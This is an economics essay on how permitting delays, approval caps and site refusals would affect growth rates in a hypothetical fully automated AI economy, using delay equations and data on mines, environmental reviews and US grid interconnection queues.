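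Jones and Tonetti also offer historical evidence for weak links. They estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for new tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. If that is right, a law that reserved many tasks for people could greatly slow growth, because most of the gains have come from giving machines new work. But the result depends on ChatGPT's estimates of when firms automated each task, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". The loss falls to 57% if they assume an elasticity of 0.1.

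Their forecasts suggest that reserving tasks for people matters most when everything else is advancing quickly. If automation continues at its historical pace, permanently reserving 3% of tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years, but if all machines improve as fast as computers have, it makes an enormous difference before 2060.

### Whether freed workers could fill the gap

Binder replies that people who lose their jobs to machines could take up the remaining work. Clancy accepts this for ordinary labour. In his example, machines take on half the tasks needed to invent things. If the displaced researchers can retrain, each remaining task gets twice as many people and invention goes twice as fast.

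*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives formulas for how much this matters. The next table applies them to an economy in which people keep 5% of tasks and machines become infinitely productive at the rest.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum gain if freed workers can't move | Maximum gain if they can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | None | 20 times |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 3.6 times | 72 times |
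| 0.5 (the worked example) | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.7 | about 1,100 times | about 22,000 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider 0.7 a realistic value for consumers' willingness to swap one good for another, so the assumptions in the bottom row are close to theirs. Binder's claim of a twentyfold gain matches the top right-hand figure, so it assumes very little about substitution but requires people to be able to move.

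Legal authority doesn't move that way. A town with 20 times as many unemployed graduates still has one planning committee. If every new plant needs its own permit and the number of permits is fixed, extra robots can't make up for a missing permit. This case is close to the top-left figure in the table, which shows no gain.

But officials can share their authority. A council can let its staff decide routine applications, and a legislature can authorize more inspectors or approve a standard design once for every site. Firms can also apply for one very large plant instead of ten small ones. So approval capacity is fixed only as long as the people who control it keep it that way. A government could in principle multiply it tenfold with one new law, which it couldn't do for copper ore or a kindergarten teacher's attention.

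Sharing authority is harder where a procedure exists to give particular people a say. A neighbour's right to speak at a hearing isn't much use if somebody else speaks instead. Unemployed workers would also have more time to object. Clancy expects AI to start an arms race in politics, with each side using it against the other, and something similar could happen at planning hearings. More people and better AI could then create as much work for officials as they took away.

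### Which human work growth needs

A task can stay with people forever without limiting growth. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential to continued growth, from "supplementary" work, which isn't. In his model, AGI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. If audiences always insisted on human pianists, for example, that wouldn't slow steel production.

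Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker where Binder works, makes the related argument that a few fully automated industries would be enough for explosive growth, even if the rest of the economy changed slowly. This seems right for physical output, provided those industries can supply one another.

Most of the sectors Cowen adds up, such as schools and hospitals, produce little that a robot factory needs, which weakens his argument considerably. The same is true of the dementia care that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep providing. These sectors could hold back GDP for decades while machines built more machines elsewhere.

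This point weakens Dourado's argument much less. In the mix of industries that Binder calculates would grow fastest, construction, machinery and metals make up more than two fifths of output, and all of them need power. Dourado identified construction and energy as two of the industries held back by a lack of permission. If the law required a person to sign off on a new power station, that approval would therefore be bottleneck work. So the share of the economy that depends on human work matters less than whether the industries that build more machines depend on it.

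### Erdil and Besiroglu's undecided view

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth. They judge it "unlikely", meaning a 10 to 33% chance, that regulation would block such growth. They give the same rating to slow automation, difficulty in controlling AI, faulty statistics, and scarce inputs such as land and energy. They rate the other four, including physical limits and people's preference for goods made by humans, "very unlikely", or 1 to 10%.

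If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them would block explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together, because an AI capable enough to overcome one obstacle could probably overcome others. They therefore put the odds of explosive growth at roughly even, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low.

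They take regulation seriously because training advanced AI needs huge amounts of computing power, which governments can monitor, and because a visible accident could frighten governments into acting. Possible rules include limits on large training runs and bans on unsupervised AI in hospitals or courtrooms. They also cite AI's military value, the enormous profits, and the falling cost of training as reasons to doubt that regulation would hold. They expect controls on AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been leaky, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

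Their main precedent is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s, the law banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out both, along with blueprints, and Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s. This is reasonable evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology from its rivals. It is less relevant to planning refusals, because England was trying to stop foreigners from using the machines while its own factories installed as many as they liked.

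Their estimate for regulation is also narrow, covering only rules on training and deploying AI. They treat land as a physical quantity and point out that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, but they don't ask how much of the rest anyone would be allowed to build on. They count regulation as blocking explosive growth only if it keeps growth below 30% a year, so rules that cut annual growth from 100% to 35% wouldn't count.

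A requirement for human supervision could matter more, even on their own assumptions. They accept that explosive growth could plausibly be prevented if people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and substitution were difficult, though they consider a quarter pessimistic. With an elasticity of substitution of one third, their formula gives an eightfold gain in output if freed workers can move to the tasks people keep, which is 23% a year when spread over ten years.

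They leave open how strict regulation would be, because they don't know how governments respond to a technology this valuable. They ask whether delays shrink predictably as the value at stake rises, and whether governments have often spent decades blocking innovations that could raise GDP tenfold. Few such innovations have existed, so there are few cases to learn from.

The argument from incentives may also be weaker for building permits than for AI. A government that banned AI would give up the whole gain at once, whereas a county that refuses a mine gives up only that mine and spares its residents the dust and lorries. If thousands of counties each made that choice, they could prevent rapid growth without anyone having decided to give it up.

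Erdil and Besiroglu have since become more confident that automation will go ahead. In 2025 they helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Later that year, they and their co-founder Matthew Barnett argued in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* that full automation is inevitable because competition gives societies little choice about which technologies they adopt. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it leaves open how many years permits could add.

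## How delays, caps and refusals change a doubling time

In an economy that could double in ten and a half months, a one-year wait for a permit might lengthen the doubling time by four days or by nearly seven months. Most of the difference depends on whether the firm has already spent its money when the wait begins. A cap on approvals can slow growth more than either delay, because it can stop growth from being exponential.

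The calculations below start from a growth rate of 0.79 a year, Binder's figure for a fully automated economy before he allows for lags. They assume that the economy reinvests all its output, that technology does not improve, and that a single kind of capital can represent everything from smelters to robots. Results without a named source are illustrations calculated from that rate, not published forecasts.

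### Delays that tie up resources

Suppose every $100 of working capital produces new capital at a rate of $79 a year, after running costs and wear. If the new capital starts work at once, the stock grows at a rate of 0.79 a year. Now suppose the new capital first sits idle for L years, perhaps because a finished power station is waiting for its operating licence or a court has halted work on a plant whose turbines are already on site.

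The capital that starts work today then comes from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller. If K(t) is the working capital at time t, it grows by

K′(t) = 0.79 × K(t − L)

When the economy grows steadily at rate g, it is e^(gL) times as large today as it was L years ago. Replacing K(t − L) with K(t)/e^(gL), and dividing both sides by K(t), gives g = 0.79/e^(gL), or

g·e^(gL) = 0.79

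The growth rate, g, appears twice in the equation, but trial and error finds it quickly. For a five-year delay, g is 0.239. At that rate the economy grows 3.3-fold in five years, and 0.79 divided by 3.3 is 0.239.

Growth theorists have studied this equation before. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey of mathematical methods, gives it for an economy in which investment becomes productive after a fixed delay. The survey describes the solution as the "maximal attainable growth rate" and traces the model to the economist Kalecki in 1935.

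| Delay L | Growth rate if all capital waits | Doubling time if all capital waits | Doubling time if half of it waits | Doubling time if delays vary around L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years | 3.5 years | 2.9 years |
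| 20 years | 0.10 | 6.8 years | 5.6 years | 4.0 years |

Delay alone would not bring back ordinary growth. A delay of a little over three years would push the growth rate below 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth. Getting it down to 3% would take a delay of 109 years.

But better machines help much less when delays are long. If machines could reproduce twice as fast, an economy without delays would double in about five months instead of ten and a half. With a five-year delay, the doubling time would fall only from 2.9 years to 2.2. To double every year despite that delay, the machines would have to reproduce 28 times as fast as Binder calculates. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about a single technology. If its factories take much longer to build than to pay for their own expansion, construction time limits growth.

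The table describes steady growth. An economy with nothing already under construction would take longer to start growing. Suppose firms in such an economy all begin investing on a single day, with a five-year delay on everything. The stock of working capital stays flat for five years and first doubles after 6.3 years. The next doubling takes 2.5 years and the one after that takes 3.3, because each wave of new plants produces another wave five years later. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, proves that an economy of this type oscillates in this way as it approaches its steady growth path.

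The equation also assumes that replacements for worn-out capital face no delay. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year and its replacements were also delayed, a five-year delay would give a doubling time of 3.3 years instead of 2.9.

Binder's lag table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows a smaller slowdown because only structures, about half of the capital, face the long lags. With a one-year lag on structures and none on equipment, he gets a growth rate of 0.60, which means doubling every 14 months. The simpler calculation, with half of the capital delayed, gives slightly slower growth, 0.57. Growth may be faster in Binder's model because its economy can shift towards industries that need fewer buildings. When he applies the same lag to structures and equipment, his results match the delay equation to within about 0.01.

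The last column of the table uses a formula from an appendix by Erdil and Besiroglu, which allows some investments to pay off much sooner than others. They conclude that delays can be "safely ignored" because growth would still be about 60% of its undelayed rate, and the uncertainty in their other assumptions is larger than that reduction. At Binder's growth rate, the 60% corresponds to an average delay of about 15 months. Delays would be harder to ignore if they averaged ten years, because growth would then fall to 30% of its undelayed rate.

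Growth is faster in the version with varying delays than with a uniform delay because the quick projects help pay for more. In that version, if the average delay is five years, nearly a fifth of the money invested is already productive after one year. So a fast track for some plants could help more than the average wait suggests, provided it covers every type of plant that an expansion needs.

For a building, L is only about half the construction time. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) cites Montgomery's estimate that nonresidential structures in the United States took an average of 17 months to build between 1961 and 1991. If all the capital in an automated economy took that long to build, L would be about eight and a half months, and the economy would double in about 15 months.

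### Waiting before spending

A firm waiting for planning permission usually hasn't bought its building materials yet. *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations* builds this into a model of business cycles in which an investment project takes four periods. In the standard version, firms spend evenly over all four periods, but in the paper's version they use few resources in the first period.

The same idea fits easily into the delay equation. Let s be the share of a project's cost that the firm spends on designs, consultants and fees when it applies, and let T be the wait for permission. The firm spends the rest when permission arrives, and the plant starts work at once. The growth rate then satisfies

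g × (s·e^(gT) + 1 − s) = 0.79

Here is the result for a five-year wait.

| Share of cost spent before the wait | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 13 months |
| 5% | 0.50 | 17 months |
| 10% | 0.44 | 19 months |
| 100% | 0.24 | 35 months |

A one-year wait adds four days to the doubling time if the firm has spent 1% of the project's cost beforehand, and nearly seven months if it has spent all of it. A regulator could therefore slow growth far less by asking its questions before construction than when the plant is ready to open.

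Millar and colleagues found that planning took an average of 17 months in records of more than 80,000 American offices, hotels, shops and warehouses, or more than 28 months when they gave expensive projects more weight. Planning here includes architects' work as well as public hearings and zoning approvals. Suppose every project in an automated economy spent 28 months in planning and 17 months under construction. If firms spent 5% of the cost at the outset, output would double in about 17 months, compared with 15 months if there were no planning stage. If they had to buy all their materials 28 months early, doubling would take about 27 months.

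The drawback of applying in advance is that firms must predict what a much larger economy will need. If output doubles every year and permission takes five years, they must apply for 32 times as much capacity as the economy needs when they apply. At 3% growth, with the same wait, they would plan for an economy only 16% larger. The fast-growing economy would also have pending applications for 31 times its existing capital stock.

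Some applicants would drop out as well. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024), in *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, found that American developers abandon about 40% of commercial projects, by value, during planning. At that rate, firms would have to file for about 53 times the capacity the economy needed at the time.

American power developers already file far in advance, although on a smaller scale. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2.6 terawatts of projects seeking a grid connection, compared with 1.28 terawatts of capacity at the country's existing power plants, according to PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023*. A grid connection isn't a planning permit, but developers face a similar choice about when to join the queue.

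Many of those requests never lead to a power station. The American Public Power Association reports that developers withdrew more than 750 gigawatts of them in 2025. In 2026 Interconnection.fyi, which tracks the queue, counted 9,018 projects totalling 1.98 terawatts. This is good evidence that firms will apply for much more than they expect to build. It gives less reason to think that anyone could process the applications, since a queue of 31 times the existing stock would be about 15 times as long, relative to the size of the system, as the American queue was in 2023.

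If firms can't apply to build robot factories until capable robots exist, a five-year wait for approval postpones the boom by five years, and planning ahead can't help. Growth can then be as fast as it would have been without the wait, as long as firms kept filing ever larger applications in the meantime. But if output would have doubled every year, on any given date it will be 1/32 of what it would have been without the delay.

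Firms that expected automation could shorten this first wait by getting permission early and keeping it until they need it. Developers already do something similar. In data on about 260,000 projects, Glancy and colleagues found that construction responds more strongly to rising property prices in cities with more projects in planning. An extra ten percentage points of price growth in a project's first year of planning raised its chance of completion by about 12 percentage points, after controlling for its size, cost and location.

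The current reserve wouldn't last long, though. Planning takes about 18 months in their data, so the projects that will eventually go ahead amount to roughly 18 months of normal construction. If building rose fourfold, as its share of output does in Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, the reserve would be gone in under five months. The reserve is also made up of offices, hotels, shops, warehouses and flats, while an automated economy would mostly need factories and power stations.

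### Caps on approvals

Applying early works only if authorities can handle any number of applications at once. Suppose instead that they approve a fixed amount of new capacity each year, equal to 5% of the initial stock. The stock then grows linearly, reaching 1 + 0.05t times its original size after t years, so the first doubling takes 20 years, the second 40 and the third 80. Growth starts at 5% a year, faster than in today's rich economies, but falls below 3% after about 13 years. Faster machines make no difference, because firms already have more machines than they can get permission to install.

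Even a generous cap would soon slow growth. If authorities approved capacity equal to the initial stock every year, the economy would be 11 times its original size after a decade. Without the cap, it would grow at 0.79 a year and be about 2,700 times as large as it started.

These figures assume that replacements don't need approval. If they do, the stock stops growing once each year's approvals only replace what wears out. If yearly approvals equaled 5% of the initial stock and 4% of capital wore out each year, the stock would stop growing at 25% above its starting level.

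Authorities could also expand their approval capacity over time. The next table starts with approvals at 5% of the initial stock and ignores replacements.

| Yearly growth of approval capacity | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Eventual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | Keeps getting longer |
| 3% | 16 years | 19 years | 21 years | 23 years |
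| 7% | 13 years | 11 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 30% | 6.5 years | 3.3 years | 2.7 years | 2.3 years |

In the long run, the stock of capital grows at the same rate as approval capacity. Initial capacity affects how long the first doublings take but has no lasting effect on the growth rate. Doubling the number of planning officers once would therefore help only temporarily. To keep up with Binder's machines, authorities would need to double the amount they approve about every ten and a half months.

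In published statistics, a cap can easily be mistaken for a delay. An average approval time of five years could mean that the procedure takes five years, or that it takes six months and the office has a backlog of four and a half years. If applications doubled every year in a boom, the five-year procedure would still take five years, but the wait caused by the backlog would grow every year.

### One capped industry

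A cap on one industry can hold back the whole economy if nothing can replace what that industry makes. Suppose every unit of output needs a fixed amount of electricity, and each year authorities approve new power stations equal to 5% of the initial stock. Once the economy has used up any spare capacity, total output can grow only as fast as the power supply, which takes 20 years to double for the first time. Machine works that could multiply at a rate of 0.79 a year would stand idle.

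Erdil and Besiroglu show in an appendix that when production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the input that responds least to investment limits growth. They were considering diminishing returns, but the same logic applies to permits.

Using electricity more efficiently would help only up to a point. If firms cut the power needed per unit of output by 3% a year, the economy would eventually grow at about 3% a year, because the fixed amount of supply added each year would be a shrinking percentage of the total.

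Substitutes can help much more if they aren't capped too. If authorities stopped approving fossil-fuel plants but allowed unlimited solar or nuclear power, the economy would still double in about a year and a half on Binder's figures, so the cap would act like an increase in the cost of power. If the cap covered all electricity generation, firms would have no uncapped source to switch to.

Copper is another example. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that aluminium can replace it in most electrical uses. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for a given thickness, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section, but it weighs half as much. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large. A government that blocked every new copper mine would therefore make electrical equipment bulkier and probably more expensive, but would not stop its production.

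Aluminium can replace copper, but smelting a tonne of it takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. If power stations were also capped, the switch would use up more of the scarce power. The number of industries that need permits is therefore a poor guide to the effect on growth. Capping a dozen industries may matter little if each has a good substitute, but capping electricity alone could stop a boom.

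### Refusals

A refusal that applies everywhere, to an industry without substitutes, is a cap of zero. Most refusals apply to one site, and the developer can look for another, which may be worse. Binder's calculations on mining give some idea of the effect on growth. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital for each tonne, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. If oil and gas extraction needed 20 times as much, growth would fall to 0.23, which means doubling every three years. So a country could turn down many of its best copper deposits with little effect on growth, but refusing its best oil and gas fields would slow growth much more.

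If a region refuses to build, the economy starts with less land and capital, but the growth rate elsewhere need not change. A small economy can double as quickly as a large one if it has every industry it needs, so the effect of regional refusals depends heavily on competition between places. The exception is a region that has something the others lack. Dysprosium, a metal used in heat-resistant magnets, comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Ferrite magnets don't need it, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. If China and Myanmar refused to allow more mining, they could limit the production of powerful electric motors everywhere.

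The timing of a refusal matters for the same reason as the timing of a delay. If authorities refused operating licences to 40% of finished plants, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.47. Refusing the same share before construction would waste only the cost of the applications. In America, most failed projects seem to fail early, since Glancy and colleagues found that developers complete more than 99% of the projects they start building. That supports Binder's assumption that firms finish what they begin, at least for commercial buildings. Developers abandon 40% of projects in planning, some because of falling property prices rather than refusals.

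Early refusals can still cause delays. If each application takes two years and has an even chance of success, a firm that tries one site after another will wait four years on average. It could avoid most of the extra wait by applying for several sites at once, but if every firm did that, an office with a fixed number of staff would have several times as many applications to read.

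## How much of the time to open a mine or power plant is red tape

The critic who replied to Davidson and Hadshar's post in 2025 said a mine usually takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, another 1.8 years for construction planning and environmental permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson asked how much of that delay was red tape, and how much faster the work could go if robots did it day and night and firms spent ten times as much. He also argued that an economy could still double every year if mines took three years to build, as long as firms started enough of them to multiply the number by eight every three years.

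His arithmetic is right if firms have deposits ready to mine and permission to mine them. His question about red tape is harder to answer, because published timelines rarely separate time spent waiting for permission from time spent waiting for money, drilling results or a higher copper price.

### Where the years go in a mine

The critic's figures are close to those of the data company S&P Global. Its analyst Manalo (2023) studied 127 metal mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. The mines took an average of 15.7 years from discovery to production, ranging from six to 32 years. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan 2024) gives the average length of each stage in years.

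| Metal (number of mines) | Discovery, exploration and studies | Reaching a decision to build | Construction to start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| All mines (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

None of these columns measures red tape. The middle one runs from the end of the feasibility studies to the decision to build, so it includes raising money as well as getting permits. Even if permits took up all of that time, they would be only a tenth of the total. But firms also do environmental studies and apply for some permits during the first stage, so the true share could be higher.

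The share of time spent on red tape is probably much higher in the United States, where Manalo says permits can take seven to ten years, compared with about two in Canada and Australia. Bonakdarpour and colleagues put the average American mine at almost 29 years from discovery to production, so permits would take between a quarter and a third of that time. The comparison with Canada is less certain, because Bonakdarpour and colleagues think environmental studies and consultation may take as long there as in the United States.

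The American average also depends heavily on which mines S&P counts. It was 13 years in 2023, when the sample included only three American mines, all open. The 29-year figure adds ten mines that hadn't opened, and assumes a start in 2030 where the owner gave no date. The National Mining Association, an American trade group, helped pay for that study, but S&P says the association supplied no data. According to Mining Weekly's *US mine development timeline second-longest in world, S&P Global says*, the association was also helping to lead a campaign to revive the federal Bureau of Mines. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives a third count of 19.1 years for the United States and 15.5 for the world.

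He also found that mines opening between 2020 and 2024 had taken 17.8 years, nearly three times as long as those that opened in the 1990s. The latest update, *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), reports an average of 14 years for 203 operating mines and nearly 30 for 29 planned ones, which it says is five times the 1990s average. Some of that increase comes from the choice of sample. The 2026 study covers only deposits discovered since 1990, so a mine that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years. The planned mines are biased toward long lead times, because any that had gone quickly would already be open. Lead times have probably grown, but by less than these comparisons suggest.

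### Years when nothing happens

Most of a long lead time can pass without anyone working on the project or waiting for an official. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, 12 of them after the feasibility studies, while the project changed hands and its owners struggled to raise money. The Goro mine in New Caledonia took 28 years for similar reasons, along with local protests. Prospectors found one lithium deposit in Nevada in 1978, decades before electric cars created much demand for the metal. Faster drilling and permitting would have done little to speed up mines that nobody was ready to fund.

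An automated economy short of metal would have less of this trouble, since every deposit would have a buyer. Robots could also drill, analyse samples and build around the clock, but some work would stay slow. The ore at the Resolution copper project in Arizona, for example, lies a kilometre underground, and Manalo expects construction there to take longer than usual.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference between countries is due to red tape. Mines take roughly 10 to 15 years to open in Ghana, Laos and the Democratic Republic of Congo, 20 in Australia and 27 in Canada. Zambia has the longest average, at 34 years, though it shares a copper belt with Congo. Geology, war, metal prices and which mines happen to be in the sample could all affect these averages.

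Some delays are plainly political. The critic noted that a robot factory can go almost anywhere but a mine has to be where the ore is, which gives local opponents leverage. Native American tribes regard the Resolution site as sacred. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked the land exchange that the mine needed, then let it go ahead in March 2026, the same month that the project's environmental impact statement was approved. The owners still need state permits for water, air and mine waste, and a Rio Tinto executive has said that production could slip from 2030 to the mid-2030s. Ecuador's government licensed the Loma Larga gold mine in June 2025 and revoked the licence in October after protests over a nearby water source.

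A mine can take years to open even after a quick permit. Michigan approved the Eagle nickel mine in 2007, about a year after its feasibility studies, and S&P cites it as a model of fast permitting, but the mine didn't open until 2014.

Many mining countries have changed their rules in the past three or four years to speed up approvals. Manalo reports no measured effect so far, and says permits are the main cause of delay for mines due to open from 2026. He also warns that public opinion and local communities will still influence which mines go ahead.

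Red tape may have effects that timelines don't measure. Manalo thinks strict permitting pushes firms in rich countries towards underground mines, which can be easier to get approved than open pits. Bonakdarpour and colleagues suggest that the risk of lawsuits helps explain why, over 15 years, firms spent 81% more on exploration in Canada and 57% more in Australia than in the United States. Their evidence on lawsuits is thin. S&P's database contains 32 mentions of litigation for American properties, 19 for Australian ones and two for Canadian ones, but they say these counts are unreliable by themselves.

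### Starting many mines at once

Davidson's argument for building mines in parallel is strong. If the economy doubles every year and a mine takes three years to build, the mines under construction need seven times the capacity of those in operation. If spending is spread evenly over the three years, the delay makes a mine effectively about 3.4 times as expensive as one that opened at once. The economy could easily absorb this extra cost, since in Binder's model even a twentyfold rise in the cost of copper mines and similar ones barely slows growth.

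Exploration is a bigger problem. A firm that took the average 15.7 years to bring a new discovery into production would have to plan for an economy more than 50,000 times as large. Growth that fast would at first have to rely on known deposits. In S&P's sample, projects in Australia, Canada and the United States that have yet to open contain metal worth about $2.4 trillion, roughly four times the value of the metal in the mines that opened there between 2002 and 2023. The first rounds of expansion could therefore skip much of the exploration, but later ones would need machines that find and test deposits far faster than people do now.

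This makes permits more important than their share of the 15.7 years suggests. Once a firm has explored a deposit, it still has to get permission, raise money and build the mine. Robots would speed up the building, and high demand for copper would bring in the money. The ten American projects that haven't opened hold metal worth about $1 trillion, compared with $36 billion in the three that have. Under Davidson's plan, officials would also receive eight times as many applications in each three-year cycle.

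### Environmental reviews

Mines, pipelines and power lines in the United States may need an environmental impact statement, the most thorough review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), if they use federal land or depend on federal money or permits. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, covers 1,903 statements in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). For those finished in 2024, the median time from the public notice that opens a review to the final statement was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 in 2019. Agencies finished 41% of the 2024 statements within two years, up from 24%.

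*Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow 2025) gives a higher figure, an average of over four years. This is compatible with the Council's median, because a few very slow reviews pull the average well above the median, and because the Council measured only up to the final statement, not the agency's decision. Reviews that finished in 2021–24 had a median of 2.5 years and a mean of 3.8 when measured up to the decision. The medians describe a typical review better, but a large mine or a line across several states may not be typical. The sample also includes land-use plans and new regulations, which involve no building.

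Very little of this time is legally required waiting. An agency must wait at least 30 days after the final statement before it decides, and the median wait is 2.8 months. The rest of the time goes to surveys, drafting, public comment, coordination between agencies, and pauses. The Council left the pauses in its totals because nobody had recorded them consistently. Machines could do much of the surveying and drafting in days, but surveys of nesting birds would still have to wait for the nesting season, and the public would still need time to prepare for hearings.

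In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for these statements, which agencies can extend. Reviews had already become shorter by then, with the median down to 2.5 years by 2021. The Council says it is too soon to measure the deadline's effect, because agencies began many of the recent reviews under the old rules.

A finished review can still end up in court. Liscow says a lawsuit takes a median of 18 months even when the project's opponents lose. The Supreme Court made these lawsuits harder for opponents to win in May 2025, when it ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges should defer to agencies on how much a review must cover. The Council's figures end in 2024, so they can't show whether the ruling has saved time.

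Most projects don't go through this. About 99% of federal environmental reviews take one of two simpler forms, and the Department of Transportation finished the longer of those in an average of 9.6 months. The Environmental Law Institute's *An “Abundance” of Questions* argues that local opposition and inconsistent state and local rules on where things can be built are a bigger obstacle to clean energy than federal review, and that the attention to federal review hides this. If that is right, projects in a fully automated economy could get federal approval within weeks and still be rejected by a county zoning board.

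### Connecting a power station to the grid

Power supply is a tighter constraint than copper in Binder's model. An American developer must join an interconnection queue before connecting a power station to the transmission grid. The grid operator studies whether the lines can carry the extra power and what any upgrades would cost. If the two sides agree on terms, they sign an interconnection agreement. This is an unusual kind of red tape, because the operator is often a utility or a non-profit company and much of the work is engineering.

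Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025), in *Queued Up*, found that the median plant opening in 2024 had taken 55 months from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, compared with 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. The 2024 figure comes from 264 plants, more than half of them in Texas, where the process tends to be quicker. According to the American Public Power Association, the next edition puts the wait at over five years in 2025, and the time from request to connection agreement at well over three.

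The wait times for plants of different sizes suggest that procedure accounts for a good part of the delay. The medians below cover agreements signed since 2005 and plants that opened between 2010 and 2024.

| Plant size | Request to agreement | Request to operation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 megawatts | 12 months | 18 months |
| 5 to 20 megawatts | 18 months | 32 months |
| 100 to 200 megawatts | about 30 months | 49 months |
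| Over 200 megawatts | about 30 months | 56 months |

The federal procedure for large plants starts at 20 megawatts, and the wait for an agreement jumps at that point. Above 20 megawatts, the wait barely changes with size. If engineering difficulty explained the wait, it should be noticeably longer for a 300-megawatt plant than for a 30-megawatt one.

Texas is further evidence, because its main grid is outside the federal rules. The grid's operator connects plants without first requiring upgrades to the wider network, and orders some of them to cut output when the lines are full. Reaching a connection agreement there has taken an average of 23 months since 2010, compared with 35 months for the most similar type of connection elsewhere. So Texas saves about a year by accepting that some electricity will be wasted.

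The time between signing an agreement and opening a plant has also grown. Among 1,161 plants with usable dates, the median rose from 11 months in 2007 to 35 in 2024. Solar plants in California have typically needed more than four years after signing. Rand and colleagues blame this largely on finding buyers for the power, getting other permits and waiting for new transmission lines. Developers also face a backlog of orders for gas turbines, according to the R Street Institute's opinion piece *If We Don’t Change Our Regulatory System*.

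Abolishing the queue for grid connections would do little for plants that already have a draft or signed agreement to connect but haven't opened. At the end of 2025, these plants had a combined capacity of 536 gigawatts, while Interconnection.fyi counts only 50 gigawatts that started operating that year. Even if two fifths of the waiting plants drop out, as past experience suggests, the rest would take more than six years to open at that pace.

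Machines could shorten both parts of the process. The studies are mostly calculation, and some operators already use AI software for them. Robots could build the network upgrades. But neither would help while a grid operator isn't accepting new applications. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 to clear its backlog and didn't plan to resume until 2026. Some developers avoid the problem by putting generators next to the data centres that will use the power, and a robot factory could also have generators on site.

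### Whether the queue reforms are working

In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told grid operators to study projects in groups, charge larger deposits and penalise developers who withdraw late. These rules, known as Order 2023, took effect in most regions the following year. FERC hoped that developers would stop filing speculative requests and that serious projects would move faster.

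The queues have shrunk. *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026) reports that PJM's queue fell from 424 gigawatts in 2023 to 31 in June 2026, and that California's halved. In Texas, where the order doesn't apply, the queue grew from 245 gigawatts to 421. The contrast suggests that the federal rules had an effect, but PJM's figure overstates it. PJM had closed its queue to newcomers, and in 2026 it told developers with old requests to reapply. Much of the demand remained, since more than 200 gigawatts of new projects then qualified for the first round of studies under the reformed process.

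Processing may also be getting faster. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median wait of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 in 2025. Faster studies under the new rules can't explain much of that drop, because a typical plant in that group applied in 2021 and may well have signed its agreement before the rules took effect. The time that failed projects spend in the queue is better evidence. Developers who withdrew in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, compared with 35 in 2025 and 40 in 2024. Interconnection.fyi, which sells queue data, takes this as a sign that Order 2023 is working. The shorter waits do show that weak projects are leaving sooner, which should free up staff to work on the rest.

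PJM and two grid operators in the middle of the country, MISO and SPP, have also added temporary fast tracks for plants they consider essential to reliability. These plants get studied sooner, but the fast tracks don't necessarily let an operator study more plants in a year.

### Power lines and reactors

A long transmission line crosses many owners' land and often several states, so it needs more approvals than a power station on one site. *Contextualizing electric transmission permitting* (Manitius, Cavert and Kelly, 2024) compared 947 new American lines that came into service between 2010 and 2020 with 33 that went through a full environmental impact statement around the same time. The 33 were equivalent to 3.5% of the new lines by number but 26% by mileage, because they averaged 192 miles. Their reviews took a median of 3.7 years and a mean of 4.3.

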